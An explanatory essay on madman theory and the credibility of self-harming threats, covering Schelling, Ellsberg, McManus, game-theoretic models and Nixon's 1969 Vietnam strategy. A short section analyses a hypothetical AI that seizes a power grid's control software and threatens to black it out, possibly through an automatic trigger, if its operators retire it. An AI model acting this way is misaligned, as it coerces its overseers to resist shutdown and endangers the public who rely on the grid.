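# Madman theory and whether an AI's unpredictability makes its threats credible

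## Threats that would hurt the one who makes them

Madman theory, an idea from the study of international conflict, holds that a threat that would ruin whoever carries it out becomes believable if the person making it seems irrational. A leader who seems irrational should therefore win concessions that a leader who seems sensible could not. The name comes from Richard Nixon, who tried the idea in 1969, but two American nuclear strategists, Daniel Ellsberg and Thomas Schelling, had worked out the reasoning ten years earlier. They were puzzling over the fact that once two countries can destroy each other, neither can easily persuade the other that it would start the war it threatens.

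Nuclear weapons made the puzzle urgent, but it arises with any self-harming threat, meaning one that would also seriously damage the one who makes it if carried out. A union faces the same puzzle when it threatens a strike long enough to bankrupt the firm and put its own members out of work.

### How a threat works

Schelling, in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), begins by distinguishing taking from bargaining. A country with enough strength can take what it wants, and can "disarm and disable" an opponent, without appealing to the opponent's wishes. It makes threats when it needs the opponent to choose something. Biddle's *Coercion Theory* (2020), an introduction for military practitioners, stresses that the target therefore makes the final decision, and that targets sometimes hold out even against very strong states.

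Deterrence means using a threat to stop someone from starting an action. Compellence, a word Schelling coined, means using a threat to make someone act or stop an action already under way. Compellence is harder, partly because the target has to give way visibly and by a deadline, while a state that has backed off from an attack can always claim it never planned one. Biddle cites the political scientist Alexander Downes, who reviewed five empirical studies and concluded that compellence succeeds only about 35 percent of the time.

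Either way, the target has to believe two things. Credibility is the target's belief that the threatener will carry out the threat if the target refuses the demand. Assurance is the promise, often unspoken, that the harm will not follow if the target complies. Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, the next chapter of the same book, notes that "One more step and I shoot" deters only if the listener also hears "And if you stop I won't." Kidnappers need both. A family will not pay if it doubts the kidnappers would hurt anyone, or if it expects the hostage to die whatever it does.

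Much of the trouble with madman theory lies in assurance, which gets less attention than credibility. A threatener who cannot make a promise of future restraint believable has what political scientists call a commitment problem. The target may then prefer preventive action, attacking or disabling the threatener now to remove the danger it may pose later. Schelling saw this logic in surprise attack, where an enemy who expects to be attacked anyway has more reason to strike first.

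### The chemist with his hand in his pocket

*The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968), first given as a lecture in March 1959, uses a small game to show why a self-harming threat is hard to believe. The victim of a threat can resist or comply, and the threatener can then accept the result or punish. If the victim resists, carrying out the punishment would hurt the threatener too. A sensible threatener accepts the refusal if punishing would hurt him more than the refusal did. The victim can work this out beforehand, and so resists. Ellsberg said that a threat therefore has a certain "built-in implausibility".

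Ellsberg listed four ways to make such a threat credible. The threatener can commit himself irrevocably to carrying it out. He can pledge something that he will lose if he backs down. He can make the victim unsure what the rational course would be. Or he can appear irrational, or actually be irrational, as Ellsberg thought Hitler was. Madness is therefore one of several options, and probably not the most convenient one for a government.

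To illustrate threats that would hurt the person making them, Schelling uses Conrad's *The Secret Agent*, a 1907 novel about anarchists in London. A chemist supplies the group with nitroglycerin. The police know who he is and what he makes, but they leave him alone because he keeps a flask of explosive in his jacket and one hand on a rubber ball that would set it off. Anyone who seized him would die with him. A younger man asks why the police would believe something as preposterous as his being willing to blow himself up. The chemist answers that he is protected by "the belief those people have in my will to use the means," and that the means alone would not protect him.

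Schelling declines to say whether the chemist is "a fanatic, or a faker, or a shrewd diplomatist", and it makes no difference to deterrence. He stays free because the police believe he would carry out his threat, although they cannot check whether he would.

Two features of the story make the chemist's position stronger than it first looks. First, his threat is a deterrent, so each day that the police leave him alone and he does not explode helps assure them that he won't if they keep away. He also demands nothing that would require him to act first. Schelling thought self-harming threats were much weaker when they had to compel. Someone who holds up a large bomb and threatens to throw it unless others move is not believable until he throws it, and by then the damage is done. Second, the police could shoot the chemist from a distance, but he says they hold back because doing so would betray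 their own bourgeois morality and serve the anarchists' cause. His safety therefore depends on their scruples as well as on his supposed will to die.

Schelling did not recommend the chemist's method to Washington, because he thought a government that has to appear responsible can hardly keep up a reputation for impetuosity, and Americans "have not the character of fanatics". He thought they would have to use "brains and skill" instead, chiefly by putting themselves in positions from which they could not back down.

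### Kinds of madness

In a second 1959 lecture, *The Political Uses of Madness*, Ellsberg described two forms of madness that could make a blackmailer's threat credible. The first is unpredictability. The victim comes to think that "this blackmailer is at least 1% likely to do anything," a line McManus quotes in *Revisiting the Madman Theory*. The second is abnormal payoffs. This blackmailer is consistent, predictable and rational, but has preferences the victim would not expect anyone to have. He may be indifferent to the losses a war would bring, or may regard anything short of total victory as worthless.

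Even a 1 percent chance of war can be reason enough to give in to a threat. Suppose, with invented figures, that the victim would lose 1 by giving in and 200 in a war. A 1 percent chance of war is then an expected loss of 2, so giving in is the smaller loss. Unpredictability can therefore make a threat effective even when the odds of war are low, provided the victim has a great deal to lose and is being asked for something small. This assumes that giving in removes the risk. If the blackmailer is just as likely to attack a victim who has complied, the victim loses 1 by complying and is no safer.

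Ellsberg told McManus in an email that he had meant the theory as a warning about how America's adversaries might behave, not as advice.

In 2019, sixty years after Ellsberg's lectures, the political scientist McManus kept his division and added another. She studies perceived madness, the belief that someone is more willing than normal to use force because they have extreme preferences or do not decide by weighing consequences. People with extreme preferences still make consistent, calculated choices, but base them on unusual values. People who do not weigh consequences may act at random, but she thinks this is rare and anger is the more common cause. She also distinguishes situational madness, which is confined to certain issues or provocations, from dispositional madness, which is part of a person's character and present everywhere. Combining the two distinctions gives four types.

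| | Extreme preferences | Failure to weigh consequences |
|---|---|---|
| **Situational** | A leader would pay any price for one historic province but bargains normally over everything else. Predicted effect on coercion: helpful | A usually level-headed leader may order an attack in a rage if an adversary defies him. Predicted effect: potentially helpful |
| **Dispositional** | A leader thinks war costs nothing and is never satisfied with what he has. Predicted effect: harmful | A leader may attack because of a mood swing or a delusion, with no provocation at all. Predicted effect: harmful |

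The predictions follow from both credibility and assurance. All four leaders are more likely than a normal one to carry out a ruinous threat, but they differ in whether giving in makes an opponent safer. The leader obsessed with one province will probably stop once he has it, so an opponent can yield without inviting another demand. The leader who always wants more will return, strengthened by the concession, and an opponent who expects that may decide to fight now. Punishment depends even less on behaviour when the leader attacks on a mood swing, since he may attack opponents whether they obey or defy him.

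Within the top row, McManus prefers extreme preferences to hot temper. Many opponents will back down if they are sure that refusal means war, but some of them will take the chance if it only might. This qualifies Ellsberg's point about a 1 percent risk without contradicting it, because a small risk makes opponents back down only if they cannot tolerate it.

To simplify her scheme, she openly assumes that the target knows which type of madness it is facing. That assumption may be tolerable for a head of state with a long public record, but it is much less so for an agent that nobody understands.

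### Irrational, unpredictable, inscrutable

Discussions of madman theory tend to run four things together: being irrational, seeming irrational, being unpredictable and being inscrutable. They come apart quite easily.

Irrationality affects a bargain only if the other side notices or suspects it. Seeming irrational changes the target's calculations, so a rational person may do it on purpose, as Conrad's chemist perhaps did and Nixon certainly tried to do. McManus accordingly classifies leaders by how opponents expect them to behave, without diagnosing them, though she leaves open whether a deliberate performance is likely to convince anyone.

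A threatener is unpredictable when the target cannot tell what the threatener will do, and irrationality is only one possible cause. In *Why Trump's madman act doesn't work*, Talmadge and Seitz (2025) quote the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, defending abrupt changes in tariffs as "strategic uncertainty", and they treat this as Nixon's theory under a new label. That seems a little hasty, because a negotiator who conceals his final position may be entirely sane and may appear so. Their own example of a madman, by contrast, is a drunk driver in a small car who races head-on at a larger one and wins because he cannot weigh what the crash would do to him.

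Ordinary emotion is another source of unpredictability. Pauly and McDermott, in *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (2023), take up Schelling's image of two mountaineers chained together at the edge of a cliff. Neither can credibly threaten to push the other off, since both would fall, but either can frighten the other by stepping closer to the edge, where someone might slip. Pauly and McDermott argue that much of the danger comes from the climbers, whereas the usual reading attributes it to loose gravel, meaning events outside anyone's control. Leaders under stress get angry, feel humiliated or want revenge, and nobody can be certain how a particular leader will respond to a particular provocation. Pauly and McDermott present this as an alternative to madman theory, because normal people are unpredictable enough to create the danger.

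The reverse also happens: a person can be mad, in the everyday sense, and entirely predictable. Ellsberg's blackmailer with abnormal payoffs is exactly that.

Inscrutability is the target's inability to see the aims or reasoning behind an agent's behaviour, which is different from unpredictability. Someone playing chess against a strong program may have no idea why it moved a rook, yet can predict with some confidence that it will win. Conversely, if a gambler announces that he will settle a matter by tossing a coin, everyone can follow his method but nobody can predict what he will do.

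An inscrutable threatener does not automatically gain the madman's advantage. A madman's threat gains credibility because the target believes something definite about him, namely that he does not mind being hurt or will not stop to consider it. A target facing an inscrutable agent has no such belief. It may imagine that the agent is indifferent to its own destruction, or it may assume by default that the agent wants to survive, as most agents do. An assurance that the agent will hold back if the target complies is also hard to believe, because a target that cannot tell what the agent wants cannot tell what would satisfy it.

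### A threat against the power grid

An AI system could also make a threat that would hurt itself. In a hypothetical case, an AI has gained access to the control software of a regional power grid, and its operators plan to retire it. The AI says it will disable the grid if they begin. Its own computers run on power from that grid, so they would stop too once the backup generators ran out of fuel. The threat is meant to deter the operators, but carrying it out would harm the AI, which puts the operators in roughly the same position as the London police with the chemist.

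They might believe it. A machine may have no attachment to its own continued running, or may do what it has announced simply because it has announced it, and the operators have little experience to tell them otherwise. The system might also have set up a script that trips the grid automatically when the shutdown starts. That would be Ellsberg's first technique, binding oneself irrevocably, and it needs no appearance of madness at all. (If copies of the system are running safely somewhere else, the threat may hardly be self-harming, and much of the puzzle about its credibility disappears.)

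If an AI threatens to cut off its own electricity to avoid being retired, the people it threatens might ignore it, because a system that objects to retirement presumably wants to keep running. They might also mistake the threat for a malfunction.

The operators might instead switch the system off at once. If they give in, it stays in control of the grid and could make another demand next month, and they have no obvious way to know whether it would. This is a commitment problem, and the natural response is preventive action, provided they can cut the system off before it acts. The chemist had some protection that the machine may lack. The police would not shoot him from a distance, but operators with a safe way to disconnect a computer would probably be much less reluctant to use it.

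## Game theory: when seeming mad raises credibility and when it backfires

In his lecture *The Political Uses of Madness*, Ellsberg argued that a leader who threatens a ruinous war is more likely to get his way if he is "convincingly mad" (quoted in McManus). Later theorists have asked when this works. Much depends on how often sane leaders would pretend to be mad, and on what the target can expect after it gives in.

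### Ellsberg's critical risk

The lecture was one of six that Ellsberg gave at the Lowell Institute in Boston, and the same piece of arithmetic runs through the whole series. Casselman, in *Daniel Ellsberg and the science of extortion*, explains it with a bank robbery that Ellsberg described in the lecture on blackmail. In December 1958 a grey-haired woman in New York passed a teller a note claiming that she had a glass of acid and would throw it in his face unless he filled a bag with money. The teller could see a six-ounce glass of colourless liquid on his ledge, and about ninety customers in the bank. He gave her $3,420. (She dropped the bag on the pavement outside, and ran away when somebody tried to hand it back.)

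With Casselman's figures, the teller loses nothing if he resists and she does nothing, 20 if he pays, and 100 if he resists and she throws the acid. His expected loss from resisting is 100 times the probability that she throws it, so he should pay once that probability passes one in five. Ellsberg called this threshold the critical risk. The teller may therefore be right to pay even if he thinks she is probably bluffing.

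If a target loses nothing by refusing unless the threat is carried out, the critical risk is what the target would lose by complying divided by the damage threatened. This ratio falls as the damage grows, so a small chance of a ruinous act can be enough to make the target comply. The ratio also limits what a slightly mad blackmailer can demand. If the target thinks the blackmailer is 1 percent likely to start a war, he can extract concessions worth at most a hundredth of the damage the war would do to the target.

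A threatener can use the same arithmetic without seeming mad. The climbers at Schelling's cliff do this by stepping closer to the edge. In History News Network's *Did Thomas C. Schelling Invent the Madman Theory?*, the historian Jeffrey Kimball quotes Michael Kinsley, a former student of Schelling's, who argued that nobody would believe a threat to jump, but they might believe a threat to take a 60 percent chance of falling. A climber who makes this threat has to accept some real danger, whereas a madman can be believed without moving closer to the edge.

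Uncertainty may also lead the target to underestimate the threatener's willingness to act. Henry Kissinger, then at Harvard, raised this objection in *Nuclear Weapons and Foreign Policy* (1957), which Kimball also quotes. Washington was refusing to define when it would fight a limited war, and Kissinger argued that an enemy might conclude that the Americans did not intend to resist at all. He was responding to people who thought the vagueness would deter attack.

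Ellsberg told McManus that he had meant the theory as a warning. In his memoir *The Doomsday Machine* (2017), he wrote that he had never thought the strategy would appeal to an American leader, "nor be remotely advisable under any circumstances". He also doubts that Nixon got it from him. People have suspected a connection because Ellsberg repeated two of the lectures in Kissinger's Harvard seminar, ten years before Kissinger went to work for Nixon. Kimball could not find any civilian strategist in that circle who recommended a madman strategy in the late 1950s.

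### What the target gets for giving in

The critical risk compares refusing with complying, and it takes for granted that complying ends the danger. The model below drops that assumption and gives the target the further option of trying to disable the threatener. It is an original illustration with invented numbers, not a published result. It uses six quantities:

- D is the damage to the target if the threatener carries out the threat.
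- c is the cost of complying.
- p is the chance of the damage if the target refuses.
- q is the chance of the damage if the target complies.
- s is the cost of trying to disable the threatener.
- f is the chance that this attempt fails and brings on the damage.

On average, refusing costs the target pD, complying costs c + qD, and disabling costs s + fD. The target picks the cheapest. It prefers complying to refusing only if c + qD is less than pD, which rearranges to:

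(p − q)D > c

If q is zero, the target complies when p is greater than c/D, which is Ellsberg's critical risk again. In general, though, complying means giving up c to reduce the chance of harm from p to q, so seeming mad helps the threatener only if it widens the gap between p and q.

Let D = 100, c = 10, s = 5 and f = 0.2. The average loss from trying to disable the threatener is then 25, whoever the threatener is.

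| Threatener | p | q | Cost of refusing | Cost of complying | Cost of disabling | The target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 0 | 2 | 10 | 25 | refuses |
| Extreme on this issue only | 0.4 | 0.02 | 40 | 12 | 25 | complies |
| Might do anything | 0.4 | 0.35 | 40 | 45 | 25 | disables |

The ordinary threatener fails because, as Ellsberg argued, hardly anyone believes he would ruin himself. The threatener who is extreme on one issue, like McManus's leader obsessed with a single province, gets what he wants. The one who might do anything is just as frightening when refused, but the target attacks him instead of conceding. Even if the target could not attack, it would still refuse him, because it would lose 40 by refusing and 45 by obeying.

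He cannot fix this by seeming madder. If p rises from 0.4 to 0.9, obeying him becomes much better than refusing him, but disabling him still costs 25 and obeying him still costs 45. Once refusal is out of the question, the target is choosing between c + qD and s + fD, and p appears in neither. With these numbers the target obeys as long as q stays below 0.15 and disables above that. (A target with a surer way of disabling him would do so sooner.)

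The chance of disaster is 2 percent with both the ordinary threatener, who meets a refusal, and the one-issue extremist, who gets his way. It is 20 percent with the third threatener, because the attempt to disable him fails that often. A reputation for madness can therefore win a concession without raising the risk of disaster, but it can also make disaster ten times as likely and win nothing.

### The commitment problem

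The obvious remedy for a threatener who might do anything is to promise restraint if the target complies. If the target believed this promise, q would fall and the threatener would get his concession. But he would have to keep the promise after he already had what he asked for, so the target has reason to doubt it.

Even the one-issue extremist has this problem if he can make further demands. Suppose the target loses another 10 each time it complies, and the chance of harm after compliance stays at 2 percent for the whole sequence. The target's total expected loss is 12 for one demand, 22 for two and 32 for three. A target that expects three demands will therefore disable him when he makes the first, for a loss of 25. Complying once and disabling him later would add 10 to that loss.

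Both sides would prefer a binding promise to stop after one demand. The target would lose 12 instead of 25, and the threatener would get a concession instead of being attacked. But the threat would work just as well after the first concession. If he made a second demand, the target would face the same choice between losing 12 and losing 25 and would concede again, so he has every reason to make one. The target can foresee this, so it does not believe him when he promises to stop.

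The target's position gets worse if a concession makes the threatener stronger. In the second case, the target would meet any single demand that meant a loss of less than 23, because above that it would lose less by trying to disable the threatener. Suppose the first concession helps him protect himself, so that an attempt to disable him would fail half the time. The target's expected loss from an attempt is then 55, compared with 40 from refusing him, so attacking no longer makes sense. He can now make any demand that means a loss of up to 38. A target that foresees this may attack before making the first concession, even if the first demand is small.

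In *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining*, Kydd and McManus (2017) modeled when states need threats and when they need assurances. They found threats useful in almost every case, because both sides usually prefer a range of settlements to war, and a state can get a better settlement within that range by making its minimum look higher. Suppose, with invented figures, that two states dispute territory worth 100, that each expects to win half of it in a war, and that the war would cost each of them 10. Each can expect 40 from fighting, so any division between 40 and 60 is better for both than war. A leader who seems not to mind the cost of war raises his apparent minimum from 40 to 50 and will probably get more. But if he seems to enjoy war so much that he would fight rather than accept less than 65, no division is acceptable to both sides, and they fight.

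Kydd and McManus conclude that a state needs to give assurances only when war would result without them, either because the parties place too little value on compromise or because power is shifting. Both conditions seem a lot like the madman's situation. A blackmailer who will settle only for total victory puts no value on compromise. That preference makes his threat believable, but it also means his opponents need a promise of restraint, which he is badly placed to give. Assurances can also be false, as Kydd and McManus discuss in connection with Hitler's 1938 demand for the Sudetenland.

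*Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* takes a seemingly stronger position, that successful coercion always requires a credible assurance as well as a credible threat. The two views probably conflict less than they appear to, because q always matters in the inequality above but needs no mention when everyone already assumes it is close to zero. The article adds that greater power makes a state's threats more credible and its assurances less so. A powerful state therefore has to rely on a reputation for restraint toward past targets that complied. A leader who seems liable to attack at any moment can hardly have that reputation.

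### Sane leaders who imitate crazy ones

So far we have treated p and q as fixed beliefs and assumed that the target never wonders whether the madness is an act. It should wonder, because sane leaders will feign madness if doing so wins concessions. *War with Crazy Types* (Acharya and Grillo, 2015) models the effects of this imitation.

The analysis starts with a small game in which country A can attack country B or keep the peace. If A attacks, B can surrender or retaliate. If B retaliates, A can agree to an armistice or escalate to total war. From best to worst, A ranks the outcomes as surrender by B, peace, armistice and total war, while B ranks them as peace, armistice, surrender and total war.

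If both sides know that both are sane, the outcome is peace. Because A is sane, it would always choose an armistice over total war. B knows this, so it would retaliate if attacked. A expects that retaliation and does not attack.

Now suppose B thinks there is a 1 percent chance that A is a crazy type who always attacks and always escalates. A sane A can no longer keep the peace every time, because B would then treat any attack as proof of madness and surrender, and a sane A would gain by attacking. A sane A can't always attack either, because B would then learn nothing from an attack, would still think A 99 percent likely to be sane, and would retaliate. The only stable outcome is for a sane A to attack some of the time and for B to retaliate some of the time, each at a rate that leaves the other indifferent between its two options.

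In the worked example, an armistice is worth 1.1 to B, surrender is worth 1 and total war is worth 0, so B retaliates only if it thinks the probability that the attacker is sane is at least 1/1.1, or about 91 percent. Acharya and Grillo give the results as probabilities, which are easier to follow as counts out of 1,000 disputes.

| | A is sane | A is crazy |
|---|---|---|
| Disputes | 990 | 10 |
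| A attacks | 100 | 10 |
| B surrenders | 9 | 1 |
| B retaliates | 91, each ending in an armistice | 9, each ending in total war |

A 1 percent doubt about A's sanity produces a 10 percent chance of war, and about nine in ten of these wars are between two sane countries. On average, a sane A does no better by attacking than by keeping the peace. It gains 1 each time B surrenders and loses 0.1 each time B retaliates, and over 100 attacks the gains and losses cancel out.

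The imitators also make total war possible. If sane countries never attacked, B would know that every attacker was crazy and would surrender, so total war would never happen. But because most attackers are bluffing, B usually fights back, and nine times in the thousand it fights an opponent who really will escalate.

By the same reasoning, there is no war if B starts out thinking A is more than about 9 percent likely to be crazy, because a sane A can then attack every time and B will surrender every time. Just below that level, the chance of war is about 90 percent. The jump is surely this sharp only because the game is so small, but it suggests that a faint reputation for madness can make war more likely than a strong one.

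Acharya and Grillo's full model is less abrupt. Either country, A or B, may be crazy. After an attack, B makes A an offer, and if A rejects it, B chooses between an armistice and total war. A crazy A always attacks and rejects any offer below a fixed threshold. A crazy B always makes the same low offer and chooses total war if A rejects it.

In this version, sane leaders have two reasons to be aggressive. Under what Acharya and Grillo call the reputation motive, a leader who passes for crazy may get a better settlement. Under the defense motive, a leader makes large demands and risks escalation to discourage the opponent from pretending to be crazy too often.

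When both countries are very likely to be sane, both sometimes pretend to be mad, and on average they gain nothing from it, as in the small game. A sane leader would do better if he could commit to pretending less often, but nobody would believe him, so he too has a commitment problem.

In Acharya and Grillo's model, pretending to be crazy starts to help a leader when the opponent already thinks the leader is fairly likely to be crazy. A sane leader then always pretends, and if the suspicion is strong enough, a sane opponent concedes what a crazy leader would demand. Pretending therefore helps leaders who already have a reputation for craziness, but offers little to a leader with a long record of moderation who suddenly starts acting crazy.

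The leader must also be fairly sure that the opponent is sane. In one of Acharya and Grillo's numerical examples, peace is worth 0.55 to A, the concession a sane B might make is worth 0.555, and a crazy B's offer is worth 0.45. By attacking, A could gain 0.005 if B is sane but lose 0.1 if B is crazy, so it should attack only if it is more than 95 percent certain that B is sane. Two leaders who each suspect the other of madness may therefore both refrain from attacking.

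### Toughness that is not an act

McManus also describes a model from Andrew Little and Thomas Zeitzoff's *A Bargaining Theory of Conflict with Evolutionary Preferences* (2017), in which bargainers' preferences are genuine and evolve over generations. Evolution may favour bargainers who are "irrationally tough", meaning that they reject low offers even when fighting would leave them worse off. They can prosper because they get better deals.

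A made-up example shows how a reputation for fighting can help or backfire. Two parties have 10 to divide, and each would end up with 3 if they fought. One makes a single offer, and the other accepts or fights. An ordinary responder accepts anything above 3, so the proposer offers a little over 3. A responder who is known to fight over anything less than 5 gets 5, because the proposer would rather keep 5 than fight and end up with 3. That reputation gets the responder almost 2 more without a fight. If the proposer doesn't know the responder would fight over less than 5, he offers a little over 3 and they fight. If the responder would fight over anything less than 8, the proposer prefers to fight too, because a deal would leave him only 2.

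This kind of madness is consistent and easy to describe. The tough responder wants a particular amount and stops when he gets it, so he resembles the one-issue extremist far more than the threatener who might do anything. The result also concerns which preferences survive over many generations, so it gives a sane leader no particular reason to think he can fake them during one crisis.

McManus counts both this model and Acharya and Grillo's as support for madman theory, but cautions that they define madness narrowly and make particular assumptions about how bargaining works. Counting Acharya and Grillo's model as support seems a little generous. In their model, when both countries are probably sane, which is presumably the usual case, a sane leader bluffs, sometimes ends up in a war, and on average does no better than if he had kept the peace.

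### Who gains and who bears the risk

Feigning madness works in these models partly because the madman is fairly easy to satisfy. Acharya and Grillo assume that a crazy A will settle for a concession that is less bad for B than a war ending in an armistice. They point out that B would never make a larger concession, so a sane A would have no reason to imitate a crazy type who demanded one. They also assume that the dispute ends once A accepts an offer, so q is zero in the earlier inequality. A sane A would gain very little by imitating a crazy type who accepted a concession and attacked anyway.

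The game also limits B to making offers, surrendering or fighting once A has attacked. B cannot disable A beforehand, so the game leaves out the third row of the first table, which is the main way seeming mad backfires. The omission is reasonable because Acharya and Grillo wanted to know how suspicion of madness could cause wars even when a settlement was always available. But their findings on when the strategy benefits A apply best to opponents who cannot strike first, and to disputes that end with a payment.

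Even under these favorable assumptions, a leader can gain from pretending to be mad while making war more likely. In the small game, B has to retaliate about 91 percent of the time to stop A from profiting. If B retaliates only 80 percent of the time, a sane A gains 1 when B doesn't retaliate and loses 0.1 when it does. A's average gain is 0.12 per attack, although four attacks in five lead to war. Something similar can happen in the full model even when B responds as well as it can. If B is almost certainly sane and has moderate doubts about A's sanity, a sane A attacks every time and gains on average, though some of those attacks end in fighting. A's calculation leaves out the damage to B.

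A leader's payoff may not include all the damage to his own country. Acharya and Grillo draw on the political scientist James Fearon's point that leaders who order a war may enjoy its benefits while soldiers and citizens suffer the losses. Suppose A's leader feels only half of his country's loss when B retaliates. In the small game, B would then have to retaliate about 95 percent of the time to hold him back, so his attacks would lead to war more often than those of a leader who felt the whole loss.

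## The historical record of Nixon's madman strategy

The phrase "madman theory" comes from one witness, H. R. Haldeman, Nixon's White House chief of staff. His memoir *The Ends of Power* (1978) quotes Nixon as telling him, "I call it the Madman Theory, Bob." Nixon said he wanted the North Vietnamese to believe he might do anything to stop the war. His staff would let slip that he was obsessed with communism, that they could not restrain him when he was angry, and that he had his hand on the nuclear button. Nixon predicted that Ho Chi Minh, North Vietnam's president, would then be in Paris within two days, begging for peace.

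Haldeman published this about ten years after the conversation, and after going to prison over Watergate, so the wording may not be exact. There is better evidence for the idea itself. In 1972 Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, told a Pentagon official that the president's strategy in Vietnam and the Middle East had been to "push so many chips into the pot" that the other side would think "we might be 'crazy'". The official's record of the conversation appears in the National Security Archive's *The Movement and the "Madman"* (2023), a collection of declassified papers with commentary. According to the commentary, the theory hardly comes up in the other discussions that have come to light.

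A March 1969 paper on Vietnam strategy contains another much-quoted line, "we must worry the Soviets about the possibility that we are losing our patience". The Archive's summary attributes the line to Nixon, but its entry for the document treats the paper as Kissinger's, probably drafted by his aide Morton Halperin. The paper is good evidence of what Nixon's advisers were recommending, but not of his temper.

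In Haldeman's account, Nixon planned to pose as a leader who raged about one subject, which is one of the kinds of madness that McManus thinks might help a leader.

### What Nixon wanted

Nixon and Kissinger hoped to end the war on favourable terms by the end of 1969. They wanted American and North Vietnamese troops to leave South Vietnam together, and its president, Nguyen Van Thieu, to have a decent chance of surviving for two to five years afterwards. In Schelling's terms, this was a demanding case of compellence, since Hanoi would have to pull back an army in the middle of a war.

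Nixon thought Moscow could influence Hanoi. *Nixon's Nuclear Ploy* (Burr and Kimball 2002), an earlier selection from the archives, reports that in February 1969 he told the French president, Charles de Gaulle, that the Soviets had "great influence on the North Vietnamese" and supplied 85 percent of their weapons. The threat could therefore work by frightening Hanoi into giving way, or by leading Moscow to pressure Hanoi out of fear of what Nixon would do next.

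Nixon had a precedent in mind from his time as Eisenhower's vice president. Many Republicans believed that Eisenhower had ended the Korean War in 1953 by threatening China with nuclear weapons. Eisenhower told President Johnson in 1965 that he had sent such a warning through Nehru, the Indian prime minister. State Department officials then searched their files and found "no documentary support in such specific terms". John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state who spoke to Nehru, had noted only that the United States would probably make a "stronger, rather than lesser, military exertion" if the talks failed. The National Security Archive concludes that the warnings were probably not critical to ending the war, so Nixon may have been copying a tactic that had not worked.

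Nixon also weakened his madman act from the start. On 14 May 1969 Kissinger told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that Nixon would accept any political system in South Vietnam, provided that a "fairly reasonable interval" came first. This probably helped with assurance, because Moscow learned that a modest concession would satisfy him. But it can't have done much to make his threats credible, since a president who could accept a communist government in Saigon after a few years does not look like someone who would risk nuclear war to prevent one.

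### Feints and warnings

Planning began on 27 January, a week after the inauguration, when Nixon and Kissinger had lunch at the Pentagon with the secretary of defense, Melvin Laird, and General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They discussed military actions that might "jar the North Vietnamese" into concessions at the Paris peace talks. Wheeler's staff then listed real or feigned operations, including landings in North Vietnam and a blockade. The list also included a "technical escalation", a threat to use atomic, chemical or biological weapons, which the Pentagon would make more vivid by sending weapons experts to the Far East. Laird forwarded the list with a note saying that he was more impressed by its disadvantages than by its chances of success, and Kissinger asked for something less conspicuous.

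According to the Los Angeles Times' *Nixon Ordered Secret Nuclear Alert Amid Vietnam War*, another proposed signal was to bomb enemy positions in Cambodia, which Nixon secretly began doing on 17 March. The Paris talks remained deadlocked.

In April Nixon approved a feint in which the Navy would practise laying mines to make Hanoi think the Navy was about to close the port of Haiphong. The plan's stated aim was to create a "state of indecision" among North Vietnam's leaders. Aircraft from the carrier *Enterprise* flew practice runs in Subic Bay in the Philippines, and the Navy shipped 1,000 mines there. It is unclear whether Hanoi noticed, but two investigators for a US Senate subcommittee did, because the head of the naval magazine could not tell them why he had so many mines. Soon the chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee was asking Laird whether the war was about to expand.

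Nixon also sent verbal warnings. On 15 July he asked Jean Sainteny, a French intermediary, to tell Hanoi that if the Paris talks had produced no solution by 1 November, he would "regretfully find himself obliged" to take "measures of great consequence and force". In early August he told the Romanian president, Nicolae Ceausescu, who had his own channels to Hanoi, that he did not make idle threats. On 27 September, while Kissinger was meeting Dobrynin, Nixon made a prearranged call so that Kissinger could tell Dobrynin that the train "had just left the station and was heading down the tracks".

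The Sainteny message sounds like an ordinary ultimatum, not a madman's threat. It sets a deadline and a condition, and it expresses regret. Only the remark about the train suggests a situation slipping out of control, and that remark was staged.

### Duck Hook

The plan for the attack that would back up the deadline was code-named Duck Hook. The Navy's first version, in July, was a 50-page plan for mining Haiphong from one, two or three aircraft carriers. Kissinger and his aides decided that mines alone would not be enough, and by early October the plan also included options for bombing cities and industry.

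A concept paper from mid-September also included two nuclear options: a "clean" (low-fallout) strike on three mountain passes between North Vietnam and Laos, and a strike on two railway lines between North Vietnam and China. The National Security Archive thinks this may be the only time that Nixon's White House planners put nuclear options on paper. Anthony Lake, one of Kissinger's aides, asked what the United States would do after setting such a precedent, and what it would do if the attacks failed.

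Military planners in Saigon drew up a parallel plan called Pruning Knife, which sought military results, while the White House wanted a brief, intense attack with a diplomatic purpose. Laird criticized the plan, warning that the United States might lose more than 100 bombers in five days and kill large numbers of civilians. He also cited a CIA judgment that a blockade would disrupt North Vietnam only temporarily.

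Public opinion at home made the decision harder. Opponents of the war had called a nationwide protest, the Moratorium, for 15 October and another for mid-November. On 29 September Nixon told Kissinger that an attack in early November might produce "horrible results" among the demonstrators, and asked whether he could strike before 15 October instead. Kissinger replied that this would "confuse" the North Vietnamese and "look as if we tricked them". He had a point about assurance, because Hanoi had until 1 November and an earlier attack would have shown that it could not rely on Nixon's terms.

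Nixon called off the operation in October. The deadline passed without the attack he had threatened, so anyone in Hanoi who had advised waiting turned out to be right.

### The October alert

Instead of attacking, Nixon ordered a worldwide alert, which the Pentagon called the Joint Chiefs of Staff Readiness Test. On 9 October Wheeler learned that Kissinger wanted a plan to show the Soviet Union that the United States was "getting ready for any eventuality on or about 1 November 1969". Two days later Laird wrote to Nixon that the actions would be "discernible to the Soviets, but not threatening". His memorandum, the Defense Department's *Test of U.S. Military Readiness* (1969), adds that the first steps would require no extra money or consultation with allies.

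Eight military commands took part. Warships manoeuvred in the Atlantic, the Mediterranean, the Gulf of Aden and the Sea of Japan, and the Navy put as many missile submarines to sea as it could. The land-based nuclear missiles did not take part, because they were always on high alert and their crews could not visibly do more. Strategic Air Command's bombers could visibly do more, and they did so in several phases.

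| October 1969 | What happened |
|---|---|
| From the 12th | Strategic Air Command stops routine flights and puts more bombers on ground alert |
| 18th | Bomber flights resume |
| 20th | The destroyer *Orleck* shadows the *Svirsk*, a Soviet merchant ship bound for Haiphong |
| 25th to 30th | Bombers stand down again |
| 27th to 30th | Operation Giant Lance: B-52s carrying nuclear weapons fly over Alaska |
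| 30th | The Joint Chiefs end the test |

During Giant Lance, six B-52s at a time flew for about 18 hours on each of three successive days. The United States had not flown nuclear-armed bombers on alert since January 1968, when one crashed near Thule, Greenland.

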